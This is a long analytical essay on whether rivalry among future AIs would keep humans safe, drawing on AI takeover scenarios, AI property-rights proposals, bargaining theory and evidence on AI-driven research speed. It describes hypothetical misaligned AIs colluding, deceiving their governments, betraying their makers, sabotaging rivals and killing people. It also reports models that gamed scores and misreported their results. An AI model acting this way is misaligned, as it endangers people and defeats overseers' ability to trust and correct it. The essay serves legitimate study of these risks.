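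In Alexander's handshake, each AI's share matches its chance of winning a war. Here Elara-3 would probably win, but it accepts only a quarter of space. It does so because a war would kill people it cares about, and because it would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Because Elara-3 cares about people, the deal includes them, but threats against them are also an effective way to pressure it.

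The AIs design a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement. Its official job is to uphold an arms control treaty between the human powers. It also enforces the division of space, which only the White House and a few other senior American officials know about. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs want new chips that can run nothing else, and making them takes nearly a year.

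During that year, the treaty requires people to switch off about 90% of the computing power used for AI, and the economy is in disarray. Inspectors watch the remaining data centers, and governments conduct intense surveillance to find hidden computers and biological weapons. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 is in place and AI development can resume under a speed limit. People eventually settle other galaxies, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them.

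The Chinese government's AI, Deep-2, also takes part in the negotiations, but it bargains in its own interest. China's rulers later lose power, and realize too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them.

### Why the deal might have collapsed

The scenario's main author, identified only as Steven, chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model, not because it seemed more likely than war. In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project explains that the deal could plausibly have held or collapsed, and that it is hard to predict which. If it had collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over, and world war would have followed.

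The danger comes partly from how quickly the balance of power could change. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and easily dispose of its rivals. Less probably, Agent-4 and Deep-2 might acquire decisive weapons. In either case, the side that gained the advantage would do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Consensus-1 is supposed to prevent this, but for most of a year it does not exist on the necessary scale. Until it does, peace depends on inspectors, spies and idle data centers.

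The misaligned AIs are also more willing to gamble than people are. They expect the United States to overtake them and make them irrelevant, so they gain little by waiting. They value control of whole galaxies so highly that they would accept a serious risk of destruction to get it. An AI in that position may prefer a very wasteful war to a peace in which it steadily loses ground.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might really have broken out. But he took the idea of upheaval followed by a grand treaty seriously because it occurs quite often in the project's tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. Such exercises are better evidence of what people think AIs would do than of what AIs would do.

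Even in this scenario, which is favorable to the idea of an early settlement, two of the AIs first try to start a war and bargain when that fails, rather than simply making peace because they see that war is wasteful.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Consensus-1 first appeared in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In both of its endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI make a deal, and governments believe they have signed a treaty of their own.

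In the "race" ending, neither the American AI, Agent-5, nor the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, cares about people. Their goals differ somewhat, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build up their forces. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1. It is supposedly designed to help everyone flourish, but it actually combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs.

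For a while, poverty ends, most diseases have cures, and nearly everyone receives a luxurious basic income. Meanwhile, robots and factories spread over the land and oceans. By mid-2030 people are in the way, and Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In this ending, people survive the period before the settlement, and the killing comes afterward, when no rival AI remains.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned AI and builds an aligned one, eventually called Safer-4. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks for an offer. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything on Earth, and will help replace the Chinese government for a few percent more of the resources. Humans survive, and most do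 very well, in a world that the United States effectively controls.

In both endings, the AIs can make the deal without trusting each other because each country replaces its chips gradually. *AI 2027* gives the example of a country that breaks the agreement when 30% of its chips are already running Consensus-1. It would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of the other side's. Cheating gets harder as more chips are replaced, so the agreement is weakest at the start, when the rivalry is still most dangerous.

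Consensus-1 appears in both scenarios because Steven took the idea from *AI 2027*, so its recurrence is not independent evidence that AIs would settle this way. He had first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

### Whose interests the deal would serve

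In all three endings, the outcome for people depends on whether one of the negotiating AIs cares about them and how strong that AI is. When neither AI cares, people die within about a year of the deal. When the aligned AI faces two misaligned ones that can threaten catastrophe, people keep the Earth and some of them get a quarter of space. When the aligned AI is the stronger of two, people get the Earth and most of space. No human in these stories secures a place in the settlement by negotiating directly with misaligned AIs.

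If people can't be parties to the settlement, they can get a share only through an AI that is. Alexander comes to a similar conclusion in *The Hour I First Believed*, which imagines superintelligences across many universes merging their values. His first reason for expecting the merged values to include concern for ordinary mortals is that some of the original AIs would have had altruistic makers. If none of the AIs cared about anyone, averaging their goals would not produce concern for people.

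Redwood Research estimates that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even an AI with a small part in a merger could supply them, though the survivors might still have no influence over their future.

The AI would also have to care about people as they are. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's goals still shape the world after nearly everyone is dead. One of its drives is to have something like humans approve of its work, and it satisfies this drive with bioengineered creatures that are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in offices all day, looking at reports and delighting in everything.

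## The view that rivalry between AIs protects humans

In the scenarios above, people get a share of the settlement only if one of the AIs cares about them. Other writers think people could be safe even if none of the AIs cares about them. While several AIs exist, each has to consider how the others would respond if it attacked anyone, and each needs rules that keep its own possessions safe. People might live under the same rules.

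This view combines three claims, each of which could be false on its own. The first is that AIs would block one another's attempts to take over. The second is that they would uphold property law because they need it themselves. The third is that they would gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.

### Balance of power

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude in *The Polarity Problem* that several superintelligences would be safer for people than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human aims. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side.

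The example assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', which gives a group of ten about a 65% chance of including at least one aligned AI. But developers train their AIs in similar ways, so a method that fails for one may fail for all. The example also gives no reason to expect protection if every AI is misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could still have influence in that case as members of a coalition, as small states often do.

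Misaligned AIs also have their own reason to stop a takeover, since an AI that tries to seize everything threatens all the others. Even enemies may therefore join forces against it and help the people it attacks. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects such coalitions to hold back any AI that gets too far ahead. Millidge also doubts that an AI could improve itself fast enough to escape them, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and hardware is slow to expand.

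The prospect of new rivals may even push AIs into attacking before they are ready. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of overcoming human resistance today and would then have to defeat one equally strong rival, which gives it a 2% chance of ending up in control. If it waits a year, its chance against humans doubles to 8%, but by then it has seven equal rivals, and its chance of ending up in control falls to 1%. It therefore does better to attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. People might see several such failed attempts and improve their defenses before a more capable AI tried.

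However, an AI that is gaining on its rivals does better to wait. If only one new rival had appeared that year, the AI's overall chance would have risen from 2% to about 2.7%. Most failed attempts would therefore come from AIs that were falling behind, and a leading AI's good behavior would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Millidge also thinks that having many AIs lets people make repeated attempts at alignment. They can observe how different AIs behave and use what they learn to build better ones. If a single AI takes over the world, they get no second attempt. This advantage is real while people can still retrain an AI or shut it down, but it is much smaller once they can't overrule any of the AIs, because they may then understand what went wrong and be unable to fix it.

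Competition would keep favoring AIs that succeed against other AIs, and Millidge lists the resulting erosion of values as a risk. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also raises the possibility that AIs will share parts of their minds directly, as bacteria exchange genes, which could make them more alike. A successful correction might then spread quickly, but so might a flaw, and AIs with similar aims would have less reason to restrain one another.

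### Peace among the strong

Even if the AIs prevent one another from taking over, the struggle could kill people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long and inconclusive wars between AIs. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, since an AI could lose the contest by delaying even briefly. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

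Peace between the AIs would not necessarily protect people either. If one AI seizes farmland, its rival has reason to object, because the seizure upsets the balance between them. But the rival can restore the balance by seizing an equal amount of farmland elsewhere. Neither AI then gains on the other, but people lose the farmland that fed them.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the risks of AI, points out that European states similarly divided African territory by negotiating among themselves in the late nineteenth century. Fourteen powers met at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 and invited no African rulers. They agreed that any power claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the other signatories and establish its authority there. This rule reduced the risk of war between Europeans but did not protect Africans from them. In 1898, Britain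 and France came close to war at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and settled the dispute by drawing a boundary.

Rivalry among European powers helped Ethiopia, whose emperor, Menelik II, bought weapons from competing powers and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. But he already had a large army to use them, whereas people facing several superior AIs might have no comparable force.

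The AI case differs from colonial Africa in ways that could make it worse or better for humans. Colonial governments needed African workers and soldiers, so even brutal ones had a use for living people. AIs with good enough robots would have no such need. On the other hand, Europeans brought their own laws, while AIs would begin inside human legal systems, where people already own nearly everything. Defenders of the view that rivalry protects humans think AIs would have good reason to keep those systems.

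### Law and property

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their aims openly. A misaligned AI that can only get what it wants by deceiving people or escaping has a strong incentive to do so. If it can lawfully earn and spend money, it has less to gain from deception or escape.

This proposal is based on the idea that peace doesn't require shared values. People and companies with conflicting aims live under common laws because fighting is risky and wasteful. Wars often begin when the institutions that keep the peace break down. An AI much better than people at earning money could become far richer than them without taking the risk of a revolt.

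Such an AI would also have reason to fear other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that each AI own its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and the computing power it needs. These rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from people.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, takes the argument furthest in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi thinks that even if human labor became worthless and people lived entirely on income from what they own, robbing them would weaken property rights in general and so threaten the AIs' own wealth. This protection would not depend on affection, military strength or even trade. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 AXRP interview, presents the idea as a way to reduce the risk of a violent robot revolution. Assadi accepts that AIs with some goals would rebel whatever rights they had.

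The argument is strongest if AIs expect to become obsolete. Today's best AI may be unable to compete with a model built next year, and it might then have to live on its savings, like a retired person. It would want the law to protect owners who can no longer earn a living or defend themselves, and those owners would include humans.

The AIs could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's. If they allowed theft only from humans, rather than from anyone weak, no AI would have to worry about being robbed after falling behind, and all of them could easily tell who was protected. The powers at the Berlin Conference drew a similar line when they made rules for claiming African land.

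Assadi's argument therefore depends on AIs believing that robbing people would make it more likely that someone later robs the AIs. They might believe this if human and AI property were closely connected, for example because AIs had lent money to people or owned shares in the same companies. Taking everything from people would then cause losses for some AIs, and those AIs would object. The protection would weaken if the AIs gradually moved their wealth into separate companies and made separate contracts, which they could do without breaking any law.

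### Trade and legal rights

The most detailed proposal for making cooperation pay comes from the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has good reason to resist. Each side may then want to disable the other first. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

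| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

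Salib and Goldstein doubt that a promise not to shut AIs down would solve the problem. People would give up more by keeping that promise as AIs became more valuable, so the AIs would expect them to break it. A contract not to attack would fail too, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power and use it for its own purposes. Courts can enforce such small deals. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a successful surprise attack, and the two can keep trading.

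Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets from people. A sudden increase in the AIs' power could make attacking worthwhile again. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could keep the ability to shut down an AI that has legal rights, because courts already balance conflicting rights and could require a fair procedure for shutdowns. This ability would help people only until the AIs entered the dangerous period before their settlement.

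There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies couldn't cheaply replace each other with machines, whereas AIs might be able to replace people that way.

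The model also assumes that future gains count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein state that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the future counts for nearly as much as the present. Suppose that after each exchange there is a chance *q* that trading ends for good. The expected value of trading is then 3/*q*, which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack only if *q* is below 0.06%. The chance that trading ends within a year must therefore be below about 20% with one exchange a day, or about 3% with one a week. Above these limits, planning more exchanges cannot make trade worth more than the attack.

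The payoffs are only illustrations, but the problem is general. An AI that expects a rival to overtake or destroy it soon has less reason to care about years of future trade. Competition between AIs could therefore weaken the incentive meant to protect people.

Even with long-lasting trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because an AI that expects people to attack does better by fighting than by waiting. If peaceful trade would eventually be worth 6,000, for example, the AI should choose peace only when it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein recognize this and hope that granting AIs rights would show them that people intend to cooperate.

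A more basic limitation is that they treat all AIs as a single player. They suggest that the first AGI might be the only one that matters, since its copies could act together and its success might discourage investment in others. The model therefore leaves out the case where one AI wants to trade with people whose land another AI is about to seize. Trade would protect those people only if their trading partner were willing and able to defend them.

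Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which would face risks or heavy losses in a war with people. If AIs could defeat humanity easily and with few losses, they write, rights would make no difference and "we are dead either way". Before the competing AIs reach a settlement, people could not win a war against them, so the proposal could help people only if they could still do serious damage while losing, or if the AIs still needed human work.

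### Work that does not pay for food

People might have useful work even if AIs were better at every task. Economists explain this by *comparative advantage*, the ability to do something while giving up less than others would. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Every hour it spends maintaining its servers is an hour not spent on primes, so it may prefer to pay a person to maintain them.

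But a person can gain from such a job and still starve. Suppose a person can make one repair a day. A machine could make the same repair, but only by giving up other work worth 1 unit, so the AI that controls it hires the person for 0.8 units. As comparative advantage predicts, both gain: the person earns 0.8 instead of nothing, and the AI gains 0.2.

The person also needs a plot of land to grow food. Machines could use the same plot to produce 5 units a day, perhaps by covering it with solar panels, so a landlord will not rent it to a farmer for less. If growing the food costs nothing beyond the rent, the person's daily wage still pays for only 16% of a day's food. Even if the AI paid the person the full value of the repair, the wage would cover only 20%.

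Barnett, who hopes that law can keep the peace between people and AIs, makes the same point about wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't set a minimum for what a worker earns. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic about human work, but its author agreed with a reader that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee workers enough to eat.

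Epoch AI uses a standard model of the economy in which output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ. L is labor, including the work of AIs, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *a*Y/L. Likewise, the rent on a unit of land is *c*Y/W. Dividing the wage by the rent gives (*a*/*c*)·(W/L).

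Technology doesn't change the ratio of wages to rents, because it raises both equally. If AIs increase the supply of labor a thousandfold while the amount of land stays fixed, a day's wage will rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology can make up for this only by letting people feed themselves from less land. Greenhouses and synthetic food might help a lot, but they would have to keep improving as the number of AIs grew.

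Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages high for many years, but he expects progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. He estimates about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what people need to live within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He doesn't conclude that people would starve, because they could also live on dividends, government payments or charity.

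Salib and Goldstein accept that wages may not be enough. They think much depends on what limits the AIs' growth. If AIs are short of computer chips, people can do useful work without using up what the AIs need most. If AIs are short of energy, feeding people uses energy the AIs need, and the AIs have an incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". A very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but rival AIs would probably use the extra energy to expand until something else, possibly land, ran short.

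The argument from comparative advantage also depends on people being free to refuse a deal and live as they did before. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that horses never had this choice, since they did not own themselves and could not leave. A conqueror who can take people's land and force them to work does not need to offer them a wage.

### A better trading partner

Soares makes a more radical objection to relying on trade. People keep cows partly because they don't know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful, but a sufficiently capable AI would know how to do this with people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that such an AI would take people apart once it could use their atoms to make a better trading partner, or a machine that worked without pay.

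An AI would have reason to stop trading long before it could do that. In the example above, hiring a person earns the AI 0.2 units a day. If that person owned the plot of land, seizing it would earn the AI up to 5 units a day, or 25 times as much. The AI could also build a machine to do the repairs. The gains from trade are too small to deter the theft, so something else would have to, such as human resistance or punishment by other AIs.

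People may be safer early in the period before a settlement, when AIs still depend on them to run mines, ports and chip factories. Killing these workers could leave an AI unable to maintain its hardware while its rivals continued to grow. This protection would last until the AIs had enough robots to replace the workers.

Soares says an AI might also kill people because they could build a new superintelligence to compete with it. A reader replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. Rival AIs might find it hard to agree on who should guard people, since each could hope that people would build something that harmed only the others.

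### When ownership feeds people

If the person in the example owns the plot, they can grow food on it however much rent it could earn from machine use. Someone who owns two such plots can farm one and rent out the other for 5 units a day, which together with the wage gives them 5.8 units to spend. If machines become more productive and rents rise, the owner's income rises too.

Shares in companies can also work, but they are less secure if their income doesn't keep up with the price of food. For example, a person who receives 10 units a day in dividends can easily buy food that costs 5. If competition for land raises the cost of that food to 20 while dividends stay the same, the person can afford only half of what they need. A fixed pension has the same weakness.

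Ownership would protect people in general only if they all owned enough before their wages collapsed. Many people today own no land and few or no shares, so governments would have to give them land or shares while they still could.

People's property would then have to survive changes in the law. Suppose AIs controlled the government and taxed the rent that each plot could earn at 40%. The owner of a single plot would owe 2 units a day but earn only 0.8 by working, and so would fall into debt and eventually have to sell, although nobody had stolen anything. AIs could also persuade people to sell too cheaply, or poison their land and water with waste from neighboring factories. People would need courts that protected them from all of this, and AIs would have to enforce the courts' decisions.

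The AIs' reasons for enforcing those decisions might not last either. Assadi argues that they have a reason to respect property while each needs protection from the others. That reason would disappear if one AI defeated its rivals, or if they all merged into a single agent, as Dai expects.

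## How long rival AIs would stay evenly matched

Any protection that people get from rivalry between AIs ends when one AI defeats the others. If the competition itself harms people, an early victory might spare them some of that harm, or it might give an AI that wants their land unchecked power over them. The danger to people therefore depends partly on how long the AIs stay close enough in strength that none can overpower the rest. This is also roughly the longest that the period before a settlement could last, since the AIs might make a deal sooner.

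### Lead and doubling time

Millidge proposes that, roughly, one AI can pull far ahead of its rivals only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the nearest of them. If two AIs improve along the same exponential path, with one L months behind the other and capability doubling every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

An AI with a one-month lead is only about 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every three months, but an AI with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable if they double every month.

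Nobody can measure capability in such units, and twice the capability may not bring twice the power. Millidge notes that among humans, intelligence is only loosely correlated with political or military power. But if allies could add their strengths together, an AI 1.26 times as strong as each of its rivals would lose to any two that joined forces, while one 64 times as strong could beat 63 of them at once.

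If the AIs improve exponentially, this ratio stays constant. Whether it grows or shrinks in practice depends on the returns to research, meaning how much faster an AI improves as it becomes more capable.

If returns diminish so that capability grows with the square of time, an AI with a six-month head start is four times as capable as its rival when the rival has been improving for six months, but only 1.23 times as capable when the rival has been improving for four and a half years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the leader's capability would in theory become infinite on a definite date. With a six-month lead, it would be twice as capable as its rival six months before that date and seven times as capable one month before. Physical limits would stop the growth before capability became infinite, but a modest lead could become decisive first.

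### What keeps rivals close

Millidge thinks diminishing returns are more likely, though the evidence is circumstantial. Developers must double their training resources for each further reduction in a model's errors. Better training methods seem to have brought steady yearly gains while the field grew rapidly, which suggests that each gain takes more work than the last. Millidge's main counterexample is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power.

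Training a successor also takes time, commonly three to six months. An AI with a one-month lead would therefore still be training its successor when its rival began training one. If each training run doubled capability, a six-month lead would allow one or two runs and make the leader two to four times as capable. Some early writers on AI risk expected an AI to improve itself within hours or even seconds because they imagined it thinking at the speed of a computer processor, but today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second.

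More chips and electricity could speed this up, but companies need months or years to obtain them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says computing power is a limit that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model's weights or by *distillation*, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, theft brings a Chinese company from more than six months behind to roughly level with the leader in less than a year. Theft can erase a lead no matter how short the doubling time is. But a stolen AI keeps its aims as well as its abilities, so theft may give the leading AI an ally instead of a stronger rival.

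### What lets one AI pull ahead

The AI Futures Project considers a fast takeoff "highly plausible". In its scenario, new algorithms make one AI vastly more intelligent within weeks, and another company soon has more than 300,000 automated researchers. Millidge leans against takeoffs that fast, but says his view may come from picturing AI automating a present-day AI company. An AI might instead learn new skills as it works, as people do, or improve the software around its model, without months of retraining.

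Much of this disagreement is about how far extra researchers can make up for slow experiments. Suppose a new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole process takes 3.3 months instead of six, so models arrive about 1.8 times as often. Even if the research took no time, they would arrive only twice as often. For a fast takeoff, the automated researchers would also have to shorten the training or find much larger improvements for each new model.

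A leader could also slow its rivals down. Millidge thinks hacking is the quickest way, because an intruder could delete a competitor's model or plant small, hard-to-trace errors. The leader could also corrupt training data or publish convincing but false research. Defenders usually have the advantage in computer security, but Millidge suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. Gaining political influence, or enough money to buy up the chip supply, would probably take too long if the lead were only a few months.

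A security problem that makes the leading company pause training for two weeks can use up half of a one-month lead. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

Governments could end a close race by combining the competitors. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American president forces one company to sell most of its computing power to another. The sale removes a rival and strengthens the buyer, although a rival in another country may respond by doing the same.

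An AI with more resources than its rivals could also win without a sudden breakthrough, by using those resources to grow faster. Large human organizations lose some of the advantage of size to internal conflict, which an AI made of cooperating copies might avoid. Millidge expects coalitions of weaker AIs to prevent this kind of win too. In strategy games with several human players, such coalitions often form two almost equal blocs that fight until the game ends. Real AIs might reach a similar balance, which could last indefinitely.

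### How much AI research AIs already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better task choices could explain part of the improvement.

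The agents' role in producing ideas may be growing too. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment.

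Epoch AI tested whether AIs could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access. They compared the results with a method that humans had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

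Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5 achieved no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading accounts of their results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew the human method, did better but still fell short of the original result. These results come from a single research problem, but they suggest that AIs had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

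METR, a group that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, made a broader estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clearly specified goals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

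Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic really were improving at 1.9 times the old rate and its rivals at 1.4, each year it would gain on them by six months of progress at the old rate. But METR suggests other explanations for the difference, such as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or its models being less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

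METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized trial of how a better model affects research speed. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A developer that kept its best model to itself could therefore widen its lead, at least on tasks like this one.

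In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts of a very fast takeoff are badly out of line with evidence from inside the companies. An extrapolation from benchmarks put the length of task that AIs could complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because researchers tend to give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat benchmark progress as a direct measure of research speed.

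So far, the evidence fits Millidge's picture better than a takeoff within weeks. AI seems to be roughly doubling the speed of research, while people still choose the priorities. The speedup could grow further, since AI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### How far apart the developers are

In late 2026, no company is far ahead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that models from Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When Epoch AI tested the two models on its own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

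American companies have led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months over that period. Restrictions on chips and on distillation could keep that gap open, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

Other measures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's estimate that the best Chinese models were only 2.7% behind, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in scores can represent several months of work. On Epoch AI's index, for example, OpenAI's o1 scores 3% below o3, which came out four months later.

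Gaps in months are uncertain too. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have been four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. But it also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so the gap depends on which releases one compares.

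If rival AIs inherited a seven-month gap and their capability doubled every year, the leader would be only 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If it doubled every month, the leader would be 128 times as capable. The gaps measured today could therefore lead to a long contest or a quick victory, depending on how fast the AIs improved themselves.

There could also be many rival AIs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers but dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Having many rivals makes it easier for the others to join forces against a leader, provided they are not too far behind.

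### Months, years or decades

Rival AIs would probably stay evenly matched for only a matter of months if they began to make a normal year's progress in a few weeks, using chips they already had, and competitors could not copy the results. People would probably avoid slow starvation in that time, since industry would have little time to take over the land, but they could still die in an attack. Such a short period favors the view that AIs would settle early and leave humans out, because an AI that is falling behind has good reason to seek a deal while it still has something to offer. The leader might refuse and win instead, but in either case rivalry would protect people only briefly.

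Rival AIs are more likely to stay evenly matched for years if they do most of the research but still need months to train each successor and longer to build data centers. Leads of a few months would then appear and disappear as competitors caught up. The 2026 evidence suggests this pattern, though it comes from companies that people still run. A few years could give automated industry time to spread while each AI was still competing to avoid falling behind, which would support the view that competition drives humans out.

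Rival AIs would stay evenly matched for decades only if progress were slow even after AIs had taken over research, or if alliances were strong enough to contain any leader. Those who argue that rivalry protects humans need the balance to last this long, or the protection would do little good. But a long balance would help people mainly if industry also grew slowly, leaving them land and time to adapt. If two equal blocs held each other in check while their factories multiplied at full speed, people could lose their farmland in the first few years of a rivalry that lasted for decades.

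## Whether rival AIs could bind themselves to an agreement

Rival AIs could stop competing before any of them had won if they agreed on terms and each could trust the others to keep them. States also struggle to trust each other to keep agreements, since no higher power enforces their treaties, and political scientists have worked out in some detail when this problem leads to war.

### Why a deal should beat a war

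In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides want. In his model, A and B dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, and each side loses value equal to a fraction *c* of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is better for both than fighting, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

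If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. If A were stronger, it would get better terms, but there would still be terms that both preferred to war.

This result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon thinks few national leaders have liked to, but an AI might. Suppose each AI values a share at the square of its size, so that half the universe is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. To match what it expects from war, A now needs 71% and B needs 55%. These add up to more than 100%, so no split can satisfy both.

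The AIs could instead hold a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize. Each would have the same odds as in a war, without the destruction. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts. But an AI that had just lost a lottery for the universe would have nothing more to lose by fighting, so its rival would need a way to enforce the result.

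### When one side is about to get stronger

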